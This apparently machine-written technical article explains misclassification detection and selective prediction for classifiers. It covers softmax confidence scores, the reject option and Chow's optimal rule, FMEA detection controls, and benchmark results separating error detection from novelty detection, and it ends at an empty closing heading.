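# Misclassification detection and selective prediction: flagging a model's errors on familiar inputs

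## Silent errors, the reject option and detection controls

Misclassification detection is the task of judging whether each of a trained model's outputs is right or wrong as the model produces it. Selective prediction uses those judgments to let the model withhold an answer when a mistake is likely. Both ideas go back to machines that read printed characters in the 1950s, and researchers now apply them to image classifiers, medical diagnosis and automated driving.

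This section concerns in-distribution errors, which are wrong outputs on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. For example, a model trained on photographs of road signs will misclassify some of them even when the camera, weather and signs are all of the kind found in its training data. Detecting inputs that resemble nothing in the training data is a separate task, called novelty detection.

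### What a classifier outputs, and how often it is wrong

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. In most neural networks the last step is a function called softmax. The network first computes one raw number for each label. Softmax then raises e to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_k))

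Here z_j is the raw number for label j, and k is the number of labels. If three labels have raw numbers 4, 3 and 0, the softmax outputs are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the classifier returns the first label. The outputs are positive and add up to 1, so people often read them as probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that some researchers object to this. The formula doesn't guarantee that answers with a score of 0.72 are right 72% of the time.

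Developers estimate how often a classifier errs by running it on labelled examples that they kept out of training. The share it gets wrong, called the test error, is an estimate of the true error, the chance of a mistake on a new example. This estimate assumes that every example, whether in the test set or in later use, is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution over pairs of inputs and correct labels. Under this assumption, the mix of easy and hard cases stays the same, and the outcome of one draw has no influence on the next.

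Real test examples are rarely independent. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe building a widely used benchmark of German traffic signs from about ten hours of daytime video. They kept 30 images of each physical sign, filmed as the car approached it, and put all 30 in either the training set or the test set so that no sign appeared in both. The 12,630 test images therefore show only about 420 different signs, and images of the same sign are far from independent. The most accurate system in the comparison made more than 15% of its errors on a single overexposed right-of-way sign.

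### Why the remaining two percent are silent

One network in that comparison, by Sermanet and LeCun, labelled 98.31% of the test images correctly, close to the 98.84% average for people looking at the same cropped images. It mislabelled about 213 of them.

Those 213 wrong answers look like the correct ones, because the network returned one of 43 sign names for every image. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) list among the drawbacks of machine-learned models that they always return a prediction, even where they perform badly. If a sign shows a limit of 80 and the classifier outputs 50, the software that controls the car's speed receives the name of a real sign, and nothing in that output indicates an error. Such plausible mistakes are common. Stallkamp and colleagues found that, for most of the systems they tested, errors were concentrated among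 speed limits and triangular danger signs, where the system had usually matched the general shape but confused the number or icon. The Sermanet and LeCun network was an exception. It did worst on signs that lift a restriction, classifying 94.44% of them correctly.

The experimenters can identify the 213 errors because people had labelled every test image. On the road, images come without correct labels. The 98.31% accuracy describes the whole test set and cannot be used to determine whether the answer for a particular image is correct.

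A silent failure is a wrong output that the rest of the system accepts and passes on without warning. Without some further mechanism, all 213 errors are silent failures. Higher accuracy reduces the number of errors but does not flag those that remain. The winning system in the same benchmark reached 99.46% accuracy, and its 68 errors came in the same form as its correct answers.

Silent failures are hard to count after the fact. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a case study of a single AI agent system over eight weeks, uses the term more broadly, for any failure that lasts a while with the status indicators still green. The paper acknowledges that its record includes only failures that were eventually noticed. A log of customer complaints about a classifier has the same gap, so estimates of silent failure need data labelled independently of whether anything seemed to go wrong.

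### The reject option

A reject option is a rule for withholding a model's answer. Each answer has a confidence score, a number that is higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. If the score reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it returns "don't know". A classifier with a reject option is called a selective classifier.

The simplest confidence score is the largest softmax output. In the example with three labels that was 0.72, so a threshold of 0.8 would have withheld the answer. The score need not be a true probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that a threshold needs only the right order. An ideal score would never rank a wrong answer above a correct one, though they say one obviously cannot expect to have such a score. The score also doesn't have to come from the model. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems in which a separate filter checks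 the input alone, before the model runs. Such a filter can be added to any model, but it doesn't use the model's output, so in practice it is mostly limited to unusual inputs.

The system that made 68 errors on the traffic-sign benchmark was a committee of 25 networks. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) describes how the networks' outputs were averaged into one set of class probabilities. Rejecting images below a confidence threshold of 0.51 removed 1% of them and lowered the error rate from 0.54% to 0.24%. Raising the threshold to 0.94 removed 6.67% and lowered the error rate to 0.01%, a single mistake.

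In numbers of images, the system refuses about 126 at the first threshold, of which some 38 are errors. At the second it refuses about 840, so roughly 710 further refusals catch only 29 further errors. In total, the second threshold rejects about 770 correct answers to catch 67 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a refusal causes. Cireşan and colleagues report thresholds determined on the test images using the correct labels, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse on new images.

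When a classifier rejects an input, a fallback has to handle it. Hendrickx and colleagues suggest a human expert, and *Classification Reliability and Reject Option*, a set of lecture slides from Naples, also suggests another recognition system. Either works for a document on a desk, which can wait. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a driving network that disengages in advance and alerts the human driver, "hopefully not sleeping at that time". The driver has to be ready, because a refused answer leaves the car without a sign reading when it needs one. A reject option only turns an error into a request for help, so a person or another system must be able to respond in time.

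### From character readers to deep networks

Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, introduced rejection into the theory of classification, according to VisionBib's bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues*. Chow treated the reading of noisy printed characters as a statistical decision. His design had one channel for each character and another for rejection, and it aimed for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. By 1962 rejection was familiar enough that *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, described estimating a machine's error and rejection probabilities from separate test patterns as the popular procedure, and addressed how good such estimates were. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then gave the general relation between the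 error and rejection rates under the best possible rule.

Two decades later, the US Census Bureau's first conference on character readers included a test of 58,646 handwritten digits, for which more than 25 organizations submitted answers and confidence scores. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, plotted each system's error rate against the share of digits it refused. The curve they fitted to IBM's entry gives an error rate of 3.5% when the system answers every digit and about 0.7% when it refuses a tenth of them. With a perfect confidence score, the system could have removed every error by refusing only 3.5% of the digits.

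The systems differed widely in design and accuracy, but in 23 of 26, refusals caught errors at a rate essentially proportional to the errors still left, so each further batch of refusals caught fewer errors than the one before. Geist and Wilkinson called this inherently inefficient. Geist also classified 10,000 of the digits himself. He refused 1.22% of them and got 0.35% of the rest wrong, less than a quarter of the best machine's error rate at the same level of refusal. One entry appeared to reject far more efficiently than its rivals because it submitted an illegal character for doubtful digits, so that 90% of its refused answers were deliberately wrong. This made the classifier less accurate and gave its refusals more errors to catch.

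Much of the later theory assigned a penalty to each error and each refusal and minimized the total. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) reports that El-Yaniv and Wiener moved away from this approach because the penalty for a refusal is often hard to specify. They instead studied the trade-off between the error rate among accepted answers and coverage, the share of inputs that still get an answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv extended this work to deep networks with a method for choosing a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a level set by the user. They wrote that nobody had yet considered the reject option for deep networks. That may be true if they meant a developed set of methods, but the traffic-sign committee had applied a plain threshold to its averaged outputs five years earlier.

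### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers who build brakes or aircraft use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to account for failures that might pass unnoticed. They go through a system part by part and write down how each part can fail (the failure mode), the possible causes, the consequences (the effects) and the existing safeguards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the method as forward-chaining because it starts from the failing component and works towards the harm. The US armed forces had a written procedure by 1949, and the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) became a standard reference.

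Some of the measures prevent a failure. Others, called detection controls, are counted on in the analysis to reveal a failure or its cause before harm follows. The SaRS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British reliability manual, gives built-in test equipment and inspection as examples. If a seal leaks in an aircraft's brake system, the failure mode is the leak, the effect is a wheel without braking, and the detection control is a pressure reading that warns the crew.

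This credit matters because analysts rate each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, with a lower detection rating being better. NPTEL's *What is Design FMEA?*, an Indian engineering course, defines the detection rating as the ability of a control to detect a cause or failure mode before the component reaches the next user. Analysts traditionally multiplied the three ratings into a risk priority number. On ten-point scales, a failure with severity 9, occurrence 4 and detection 8 scores 288. Improving the detection rating to 2 lowers the score to 72, even though the failure is just as frequent and severe as before. The joint handbook of the American and German car industries has since replaced the product with a table of action priorities, as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains, but detection remains one of the three ratings. According to AIAG's *(FMEA)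 Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*, the same handbook has a new chapter on monitoring and system response. A reject option with its fallback seems to belong there, since it works while the product is in use.

Engineers have begun to extend the method to machine learning. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists brittleness and miscalibration (confidence scores that do not match actual accuracy) among model failures. It also says that unclear escalation paths and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure.

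For a traffic-sign classifier, the failure mode would be a wrong speed limit and the effect a car driving at the wrong speed. The reject option is a questionable detection control for this failure because the softmax score it relies on comes from the same computation that produced the wrong label. The pressure gauge in the brake example, by contrast, measures something that a leak physically changes. A low score marks an uncertain answer, which may be correct, and a wrong answer can have a high score. Before claiming the better detection rating, an analyst therefore has to establish when refusing uncertain answers counts as detection.

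## Wrong answers on familiar inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Evaluating a reject option requires deciding whether it should detect wrong outputs or unusual inputs. Researchers have tested confidence scores on both, and many papers use the second as a substitute for the first. The two overlap, but a score that detects unusual inputs well can be worse than the plain softmax score at detecting errors.

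### Failure labels and outlier labels

The failure label is 1 if the model's predicted label differs from the correct one and 0 otherwise. The outlier label records whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that the outlier label does not depend on the classifier. Retraining a model will change which images it gets wrong, and therefore the failure labels, without changing the outlier labels.

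Take a classifier that has learned 43 types of German traffic sign from daytime video. All four combinations of the two labels can occur:

| | Output correct | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A clear 50 sign, read as 50 | An ordinary 80 sign, read as 50 |
| **Foreign input** | A 50 sign filmed at night, read as 50 | A parking sign, which is not among the 43 types, read as "ahead only" |

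The misread 80 sign is an in-distribution error. The parking sign is a different problem because none of the classifier's possible outputs is correct for it.

Whether the night-time sign belongs in the table depends on how "unfamiliar" is defined. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the image has changed but its correct label is still among the classifier's options, from new-class shift, where the correct label is missing. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) counts only new classes as unfamiliar, such as a car shown to a classifier of pets. Under that definition, any answer to an unfamiliar input is wrong, but many wrong answers also occur on familiar inputs.

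### Three hard cases

A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is familiar if the training data contain many like it, as they do here. Suppose half of the digits with this shape were meant as 4s. A classifier that always returns 4 for them will be wrong half the time, however much data it has learned from, and a novelty detector will not flag them. The failure label also has a weakness here, because somebody has to decide what the correct answer is. Jaeger and colleagues found that some confident errors on one set of photographs came from ambiguous labels, such as the label on a picture of a bird in front of a monitor. A classifier that names the object the label leaves out has failed according to the label, though a person might accept its answer.

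When an input belongs to a rare subclass, whether it counts as an outlier can depend on how the training data was collected. Suppose a classifier that separates apes from bears is given a picture of an ape whose breed appears nowhere in its training set. If the photographers worked only in places where that breed doesn't live, the picture is out-of-distribution. But if the breed makes up one in 100,000 photographs from the same source and the sample happened to miss it, the picture belongs to the training distribution, and calling it a bear is an in-distribution error. The picture is equally unlike the training images in both cases. The failure label doesn't depend on how the data was collected, because "ape" is the right answer either way.

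If a classifier gets a blurred image right, the failure label is 0, but the outlier label depends on how much blur counts as normal. Rejecting the image would be a false alarm, and such false alarms can far outnumber the errors caught. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, was right on 98.8% of ordinary test images and 93.2% of artificially corrupted ones. A perfect detector of corruption would therefore reject about 93 correct answers for every 7 errors it caught, and would accept every error on the clean images. On wildlife photographs, the same type of network was slightly more accurate on the shifted test set (74.0%) than on the ordinary one (72.8%), so the outlier label did not help identify errors there.

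### Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection

Hendrickx and colleagues sort refusals by why the model is likely to be wrong. They write h for the model and h\* for the true relation between inputs and correct outputs. An ideal rejector would refuse an input x whenever the distance between h(x) and h\*(x) exceeds a tolerance ε. For classification the tolerance is usually zero, so the ideal rejector refuses exactly the inputs whose failure label is 1. Since nobody knows h\*, a real rejector has to estimate where h and h\* differ.

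Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the true relation between inputs and labels, even with more training data. One cause is overlap between classes, as with a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. The overlap may come from missing information, since the same digit might be easy to read if the classifier also saw other digits by the same writer. Another cause is a model that is too simple, such as one that draws a straight line between classes separated by a curve.

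The term "ambiguity rejection" fits errors caused by overlapping classes better than errors caused by an overly simple model. A straight-line classifier can be wrong about an input that any person would find clear, and its confidence will be high if the input lies far from the line. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes ambiguity rejection more narrowly, as rejecting an input that falls in a region where the label is ambiguous. This description excludes confident errors caused by a badly chosen model, which are the errors a confidence score is most likely to miss.

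Novelty rejection applies when an input is too unlike the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes: training sets never cover every situation, sensors break, conditions drift over time, and attackers construct inputs to mislead the model.

Ambiguity rejection uses P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, which ordinary neural classifiers estimate, while novelty rejection uses P(X), which describes how common such inputs are in the training data. For the doubtful digit, P(X) is high and P(Y|X) is split between two labels. For the parking sign, P(X) should be low, but P(Y|X) may be concentrated almost entirely on one wrong label. A model of the joint probability P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) could support both kinds of rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues caution that such a model is hard to learn when inputs have many features, as images do, because capturing how all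 the features relate to one another takes either an enormous training set or strong assumptions.

### The FD-Shifts study

Jaeger and colleagues found that researchers in four fields all claimed to detect a classifier's failures but tested their scores in incompatible ways. Those in misclassification detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation worked almost entirely with ordinary test data, while those in novelty detection used only classes absent from training. All four groups paid little attention to covariate shifts such as blur or new breeds, although engineers who study classifier accuracy had built many test sets for these conditions.

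They object mainly to the outlier label. Most papers on novelty detection start from a classifier and state the goal of detecting its failures, but then measure how well a score recognizes unfamiliar data. Such a test counts accepting a familiar input as correct, even when the classifier gets that input wrong.

Jaeger and colleagues also object to judging a confidence score only by how well it separates errors from correct answers. Some methods change the classifier's training, which changes the errors it makes. A method that makes the classifier less accurate can get a better result if the added errors are easy to spot, much like the entry in the 1992 digit test that submitted illegal characters on purpose. They therefore compare methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate among accepted answers over all thresholds and so also penalizes a loss of accuracy.

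Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, uses six image collections: house numbers (SVHN), small pictures in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), wildlife photographs (iWildCam), tissue slides (CAMELYON-17) and everyday photographs in 13 broad categories (BREEDS). Besides ordinary test images, the benchmark has four kinds of shifted data:

- CIFAR images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths
- test images from subclasses or settings that the training data left out
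- new classes similar to the training classes, in some cases made by holding back 40% of the classes during training
- images from entirely different collections

The team trained convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and a vision transformer, a newer design already trained on a large general collection. They compared the largest softmax output with about a dozen other scores on these networks, and computed softmax at high numerical precision because rounding makes it rank inputs less accurately. Some of the other scores use the raw numbers before softmax or average many runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. Three others come from methods that train the network to output its own confidence. The team used the Mahalanobis distance only with the transformer. It measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, relative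 to how much the training features vary.

The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for the vision transformer, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better.

| Training data | Test data | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, broad categories | Unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 as foreign classes | 238 | 219 |
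| CIFAR-100 | SVHN as foreign classes | 456 | 470 |
| SVHN | Ordinary test images | 4.02 | 5.21 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 as foreign classes | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| iWildCam | Held-out species | 267 | 360 |

Softmax was clearly better than Mahalanobis distance on ordinary test images. Of the nine scores tried on the transformer, Mahalanobis distance ranked last on five of the six datasets and seventh on the other. The order often reversed on images from unfamiliar classes, as it did when the house-number model was shown CIFAR-10 pictures. But softmax stayed ahead when the CIFAR-100 model was shown house numbers, and on held-out wildlife species.

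The gap between 52.7 and 48.8 is bigger than it looks, because even a perfect ranking would score about 47. About 29% of the images in that test were foreign, and the average includes thresholds so low that the system must accept some of them. Mahalanobis distance therefore removed roughly two-thirds of the avoidable error. However, Jaeger and colleagues removed the classifier's mistakes on familiar images from all the tests with foreign classes, to keep the focus on novelty. Those tests compare only correct answers with foreign inputs, so a good result in them is no evidence that a score can catch errors on familiar images.

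The team concluded that no published method consistently beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, though some methods did beat it on individual tests. On ordinary tissue slides, a trained confidence output called Deep Gamblers scored 4.08, compared with 10.1 for the convolutional network's softmax (lower is better). On shifted slides it did worse than softmax, scoring 218 against 143. The paper also somewhat understates the case for novelty scores. It says that their advantage disappears on new classes similar to the training classes, except for Mahalanobis distance on house numbers, but its own results also rank Mahalanobis distance first when the CIFAR-100 model was tested on CIFAR-10 classes and vice versa.

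Theorists separate uncertainty that comes from the data, as with the doubtful digit, from uncertainty that comes from a model's lack of knowledge, and they have proposed a measure for each. If these worked as intended, the measure of missing knowledge should have done better on unfamiliar inputs, but Jaeger and colleagues found no such pattern. These measures therefore could not reliably distinguish the two reasons for refusing to answer, even though the reasons are distinct in theory.

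The study first appeared in 2022 and was finalized in 2023, so it leaves out scores invented since. Guérin and colleagues similarly argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) that developers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024), Liang, Peng and Sun proposed generalized selective classification, which extends the reject option to cover ordinary errors, covariate shifts and new classes together.

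### Scores that combine errors and novelty

There is a good argument for treating both problems together. A deployed classifier will receive both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and Xia and Bouganis note that it doesn't need to distinguish a misclassified familiar image from an unfamiliar one, because it should reject both. Novelty detection instead separates all familiar inputs, whether classified correctly or not, from unfamiliar ones. A score can therefore improve at novelty detection by assigning higher confidence to familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

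The energy score, a popular novelty score, has this problem. It is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each raw number, and a higher value means that the input looks more familiar. Suppose a clear digit produces the raw numbers 4, 0 and 0, and the digit between 4 and 9 produces 4, 4 and 0. The largest softmax output is 0.96 for the clear digit and 0.50 for the doubtful one, so softmax ranks the clear digit as more trustworthy. The energy score reverses this ranking, with 4.04 for the clear digit and 4.70 for the doubtful one, because strong evidence for two labels raises the sum.

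Xia and Bouganis measured the effect with a network that sorted photographs into 200 classes and got 19% of familiar ones wrong. With the softmax score, correct answers scored higher than errors 90.4% of the time and higher than unfamiliar inputs 91.0% of the time, the latter averaged over nine collections of unfamiliar inputs. The energy score raised the figure for unfamiliar inputs to 92.1% but lowered the figure for errors to 82.1%. With thresholds that accepted 95% of correct answers, softmax flagged about 48% of the errors and energy flagged 30%.

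Their own method, called SIRC, keeps the softmax score and adds a second score that responds only to novelty:

C = −(S₁max − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁ is the softmax score, S₁max is its highest possible value, and S₂ is computed from the network's internal features. The settings a and b are calculated from familiar data alone. a is three standard deviations below the average of S₂, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. For an input with typical features, the second bracket is about 1.05, so the combined score depends almost entirely on the softmax score. If S₂ is six standard deviations below average, the bracket is about 21. The combined score of an input with a softmax score of 0.9 then falls from −0.105 to −2.1, well below the roughly −0.5 given to a familiar input with a softmax score of 0.5. The formula can't flag an unfamiliar input whose softmax score is exactly 1,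 because that input still receives the highest possible combined score.

One version of SIRC raised the result on unfamiliar inputs from 91.0% to 92.6% and lowered the result on errors by less than 0.2 points. The gain is useful for a system that will encounter unfamiliar inputs, but this version does not help detect errors on familiar ones. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, it still accepted about 52% of errors, the same as softmax alone.

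How to weigh the two kinds of failure depends on the application. Xia and Bouganis give a weight of β to an accepted error on a familiar input and 1 − β to an accepted foreign input. A developer can choose β but can't control the share of inputs that will be foreign, and usually knows little about it. The ranking of methods changed with both β and this share. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, give the combination a stronger theoretical basis. They show formally why simply reusing existing scores for errors or for novelty may be inadequate when both kinds of input occur. Their plug-in estimators, which start from a theoretically justified rule and replace its unknown quantities with estimates, performed competitively with methods from both fields.

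Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, argue against using a single score to detect both errors on familiar inputs and inputs that are unfamiliar. Their system accepts an answer only if a novelty score passes one threshold and a confidence score passes another. Accepting either a wrong answer or an unfamiliar input counts as a failure. In one comparison, the CutMix training method slightly raised accuracy and improved novelty detection but worsened the ranking of errors on familiar images. Testing the two kinds of detection separately gave no clear winner between CutMix and ordinary training, while the joint measures favoured ordinary training.

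Part of the advantage of two thresholds comes from how Li and colleagues measure it. One of their measures is the best result from any pair of thresholds on labelled test data, including the unfamiliar examples. Two thresholds can never do worse than one on this measure, because one of them can be set so low that it rejects nothing. A developer, however, has to fix both thresholds before the unfamiliar inputs arrive. Adding a novelty score helped noticeably when the unfamiliar images were very unlike the training data, but only marginally when they resembled it.

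## The best possible rule for refusing, and why some errors cannot be flagged

Any rule that refuses uncertain answers will withhold some correct ones and let some errors through. To find out how well such a rule could do, theorists start by assuming that the developer knows the true probability of every label for every input, but some errors remain even in this ideal case.

### Chow's rule

Chow's 1970 paper describes the best rule for this ideal case. Suppose an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a refusal costs d. Write P(j|x) for the probability that j is the correct label of input x. The answer j is wrong with probability 1 − P(j|x), so that is also its expected cost. The cheapest answer is the most probable label, at an expected cost of 1 − max P(j|x). A refusal costs d whatever the correct label is, so refusing is cheaper when

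max P(j|x) < 1 − d

The choice made for one input does not affect the loss on the others, so choosing the option with the lower loss for each input gives the lowest possible total loss.

If the penalty d for refusing is too high, refusing is never worthwhile. With two classes, the more probable label is right at least half the time, which is why *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) limits d to between 0 and 1/2. With ten digits, the upper limit is 0.9.

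Take 1,000 handwritten digits in four groups:

| Group | Digits | Highest class probability | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 0.99 | 7 |
| Slightly untidy | 200 | 0.90 | 20 |
| Badly written | 60 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Halfway between 4 and 9 | 40 | 0.50 | 20 |

A system that answers every digit makes 62 errors on average. If a refusal counts as 0.2 errors, the threshold is 0.8 and the system refuses the last two groups. It then makes 27 errors, and its 100 refusals add 20, for a total of 47. If a refusal counts as 0.05 errors, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the system also refuses the untidy digits, which leaves 7 errors and a total of 22.

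At the threshold of 0.8, the 100 refusals catch 35 errors and withhold 65 correct answers. No other choice of 100 digits would catch more errors on average.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the refusals alone. As d falls below 0.5, the rule starts refusing the 40 halfway digits, each of which had a 0.5 chance of being wrong, which removes 20 errors. As d falls further, the rule refuses the other groups too, removing 15, 20 and 7 errors, and the sum is the original 62. This calculation needs no labelled digits, but it relies entirely on the class probabilities. If a model reports 0.99 for answers that are right only 90% of the time, the estimated error rate for those answers will be ten times too low. When the probabilities are wrong, a single threshold also may no longer give the best trade-off, and a separate threshold for each class can do better.

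### Three ways to pose the problem

Chow's rule needs a price for refusals, and a developer may not have one. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that errors and refusals may even have costs in different physical units. They compare the fixed-cost problem with two alternatives that need no such price:

| Problem | The developer sets | The rule should achieve | Setting for the digits |
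|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | the cost of a refusal | the lowest total cost | 0.2 |
| Risk limit | the highest acceptable selective risk | the highest coverage | 3% |
| Fixed coverage | the lowest acceptable coverage | the lowest selective risk | 90% |

Selective risk is the error rate among accepted answers. With these settings, the solution to all three problems for the digits is to accept the clear and slightly untidy groups and refuse the rest. The fixed-coverage version suits an office whose staff can check only a limited number of refused cases a day. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* describes this limit as a bottleneck in processing the refused inputs.

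Franc and colleagues proved that the three problems always share one form of optimal strategy. For each input, the strategy uses the expected cost of the classifier's answer h(x):

r(x) = Σ P(y|x) × ℓ(y, h(x))

Here ℓ(y, h(x)) is the loss from answering h(x) when the correct label is y, and the sum runs over all labels. If every error has a loss of 1, r(x) is the chance that the answer is wrong. The system accepts answers with r(x) below a threshold and refuses those above it. For answers exactly at the threshold, it may have to accept a random share. The three problems differ only in how they determine the threshold and this share.

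The random share matters if the developer of the digit reader lowers the risk limit to 2%. The clear digits have a risk of 1%, so the system can also accept 43.75% of the untidy digits at random, or 87.5 on average. That gives 15.75 errors in 787.5 answers, exactly 2%. Each accepted untidy digit has a 10% risk, five times the limit, but the system can still accept it because the limit applies to the average over all accepted answers. When risks vary continuously, hardly any inputs fall exactly on the threshold, so the system doesn't need to randomize.

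Franc and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier formal definition of the fixed-coverage problem. However, *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* credits Chow's 1957 paper with the best rule under a limit on refusals. The two problems are essentially the same, because at a fixed coverage the rule that accepts the fewest errors also has the lowest selective risk.

The proof covers two situations that a plain threshold on the highest class probability does not. In the first, some errors are worse than others, as when misreading a 50 speed limit sign as 80 is more dangerous than misreading an 80 sign as 50. In the second, the classifier is poor and the developer can't change it. The best rule then ranks the classifier's answers by their true risk, which can be very different from the risk implied by its softmax outputs.

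### The perfect-ordering bound

An even more favourable case is a score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Let a be the classifier's accuracy without refusals and c the coverage. If c is no greater than a, the system can fill its quota with correct answers alone. Beyond that point it has used up the correct answers and must accept errors as well. The highest possible accuracy among accepted answers is therefore

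- 1, if c ≤ a
- a/c, if c > a

The digit reader is 93.8% accurate, so the bound at 90% coverage is 100%. Chow's rule reaches 97%. At 96% coverage, the bound is 97.7% and Chow's rule reaches 95.6%.

Chow's rule falls short of the bound here even though it has the true class probabilities. To reach the bound, a system would have to accept the halfway digits it got right and refuse the ones it got wrong, and nothing in the images distinguishes the two. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) state in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that the bound assumes no label noise, meaning that the input fully determines the correct label.

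### Five sources of the shortfall

Rabanser and Papernot define the selective-classification gap as the difference between the bound and a system's actual accuracy at the same coverage. They show that, with high probability, the gap measured on a test set is at most the sum of five terms, which account for label noise, model capacity, ranking error, finite samples, and shift or implementation.

The paper describes this sum as an error budget, but it doesn't divide the gap into five parts. When the digit reader answers everything, its accuracy equals the bound and the gap is zero, yet the label noise term is still 6.2 percentage points. The terms also interact, since a larger model often ranks its answers better as well.

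**Label noise** is the average chance, over the accepted inputs, that even the best possible answer is wrong. For the digit reader at 90% coverage it is 3 points, which accounts for the whole gap. Rabanser and Papernot varied the noise in an artificial dataset called two moons, made up of two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. As they raised the noise setting from 0.1 through 0.33 and 0.66 to 1.5, the crescents spread into each other and accuracy at a given coverage fell. They found the same pattern in photographs whose labels people disagreed about, comparing the noisiest 10%, 25% and 50%.

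They also tested Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. They summarized each result as the area of the gap over all coverages, where lower is better. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the area was 0.107 on the full test, 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random ranking would give an area of −a ln a, which is never more than 0.37, so the softmax score did little better than chance on the noisiest quarter. Label noise probably doesn't explain all of this, because the split relied on agreement between people and language models, and they may also disagree about a hard question that has one clear answer.

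**Model capacity** covers errors that a better classifier would avoid on the same inputs. On two moons, a small neural network came closer to the bound than logistic regression, which can only draw a straight line between the classes. Larger image networks also came closer to the bound on CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 types of car. The formula printed for the model capacity term doesn't match its description, because in a two-class problem it gives a large value to a classifier that is confidently right about the second class.

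We can use the language models to check whether the larger model also ranked its answers better. The last column below shows the gap area divided by the area a random ranking would leave at the same accuracy.

| Test | Gemma 3 model | Accuracy | Gap area | Share of random gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 35% |
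| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 37% |

The gap shrank on both tests, which Rabanser and Papernot present as a benefit of capacity. The larger model made fewer errors, but by the measure in the last column it was no better at separating them from its correct answers.

**Ranking error** is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs at a given coverage. Suppose the digit reader's score wrongly places 60 untidy digits below the 60 badly written ones. At 90% coverage, the system then refuses the untidy digits and accepts the badly written ones. It makes 36 errors in 900 answers instead of 27, so the ranking error is 1 percentage point.

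This term can be hard to reduce. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that rescaling the softmax outputs to match accuracy more closely left the gap largely unchanged, because it hardly altered the ranking. Of the methods they compared, averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

A finite test set adds random error to the measured gap. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

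**Shift and implementation** covers the remaining practical problems, such as training that stops short of the best solution, scores that tie after rounding, and a threshold set on too few examples. If a developer aims for 90% coverage and sets the threshold on 100 examples, the actual coverage will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for 1,000 examples. To study shift, Rabanser and Papernot sheared, rotated and moved the two crescents after training. They also tested image classifiers on corrupted photographs and on tissue slides from a different hospital. The stronger the shift, the further accuracy fell below the bound.

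### An ambiguous digit and a misread sign

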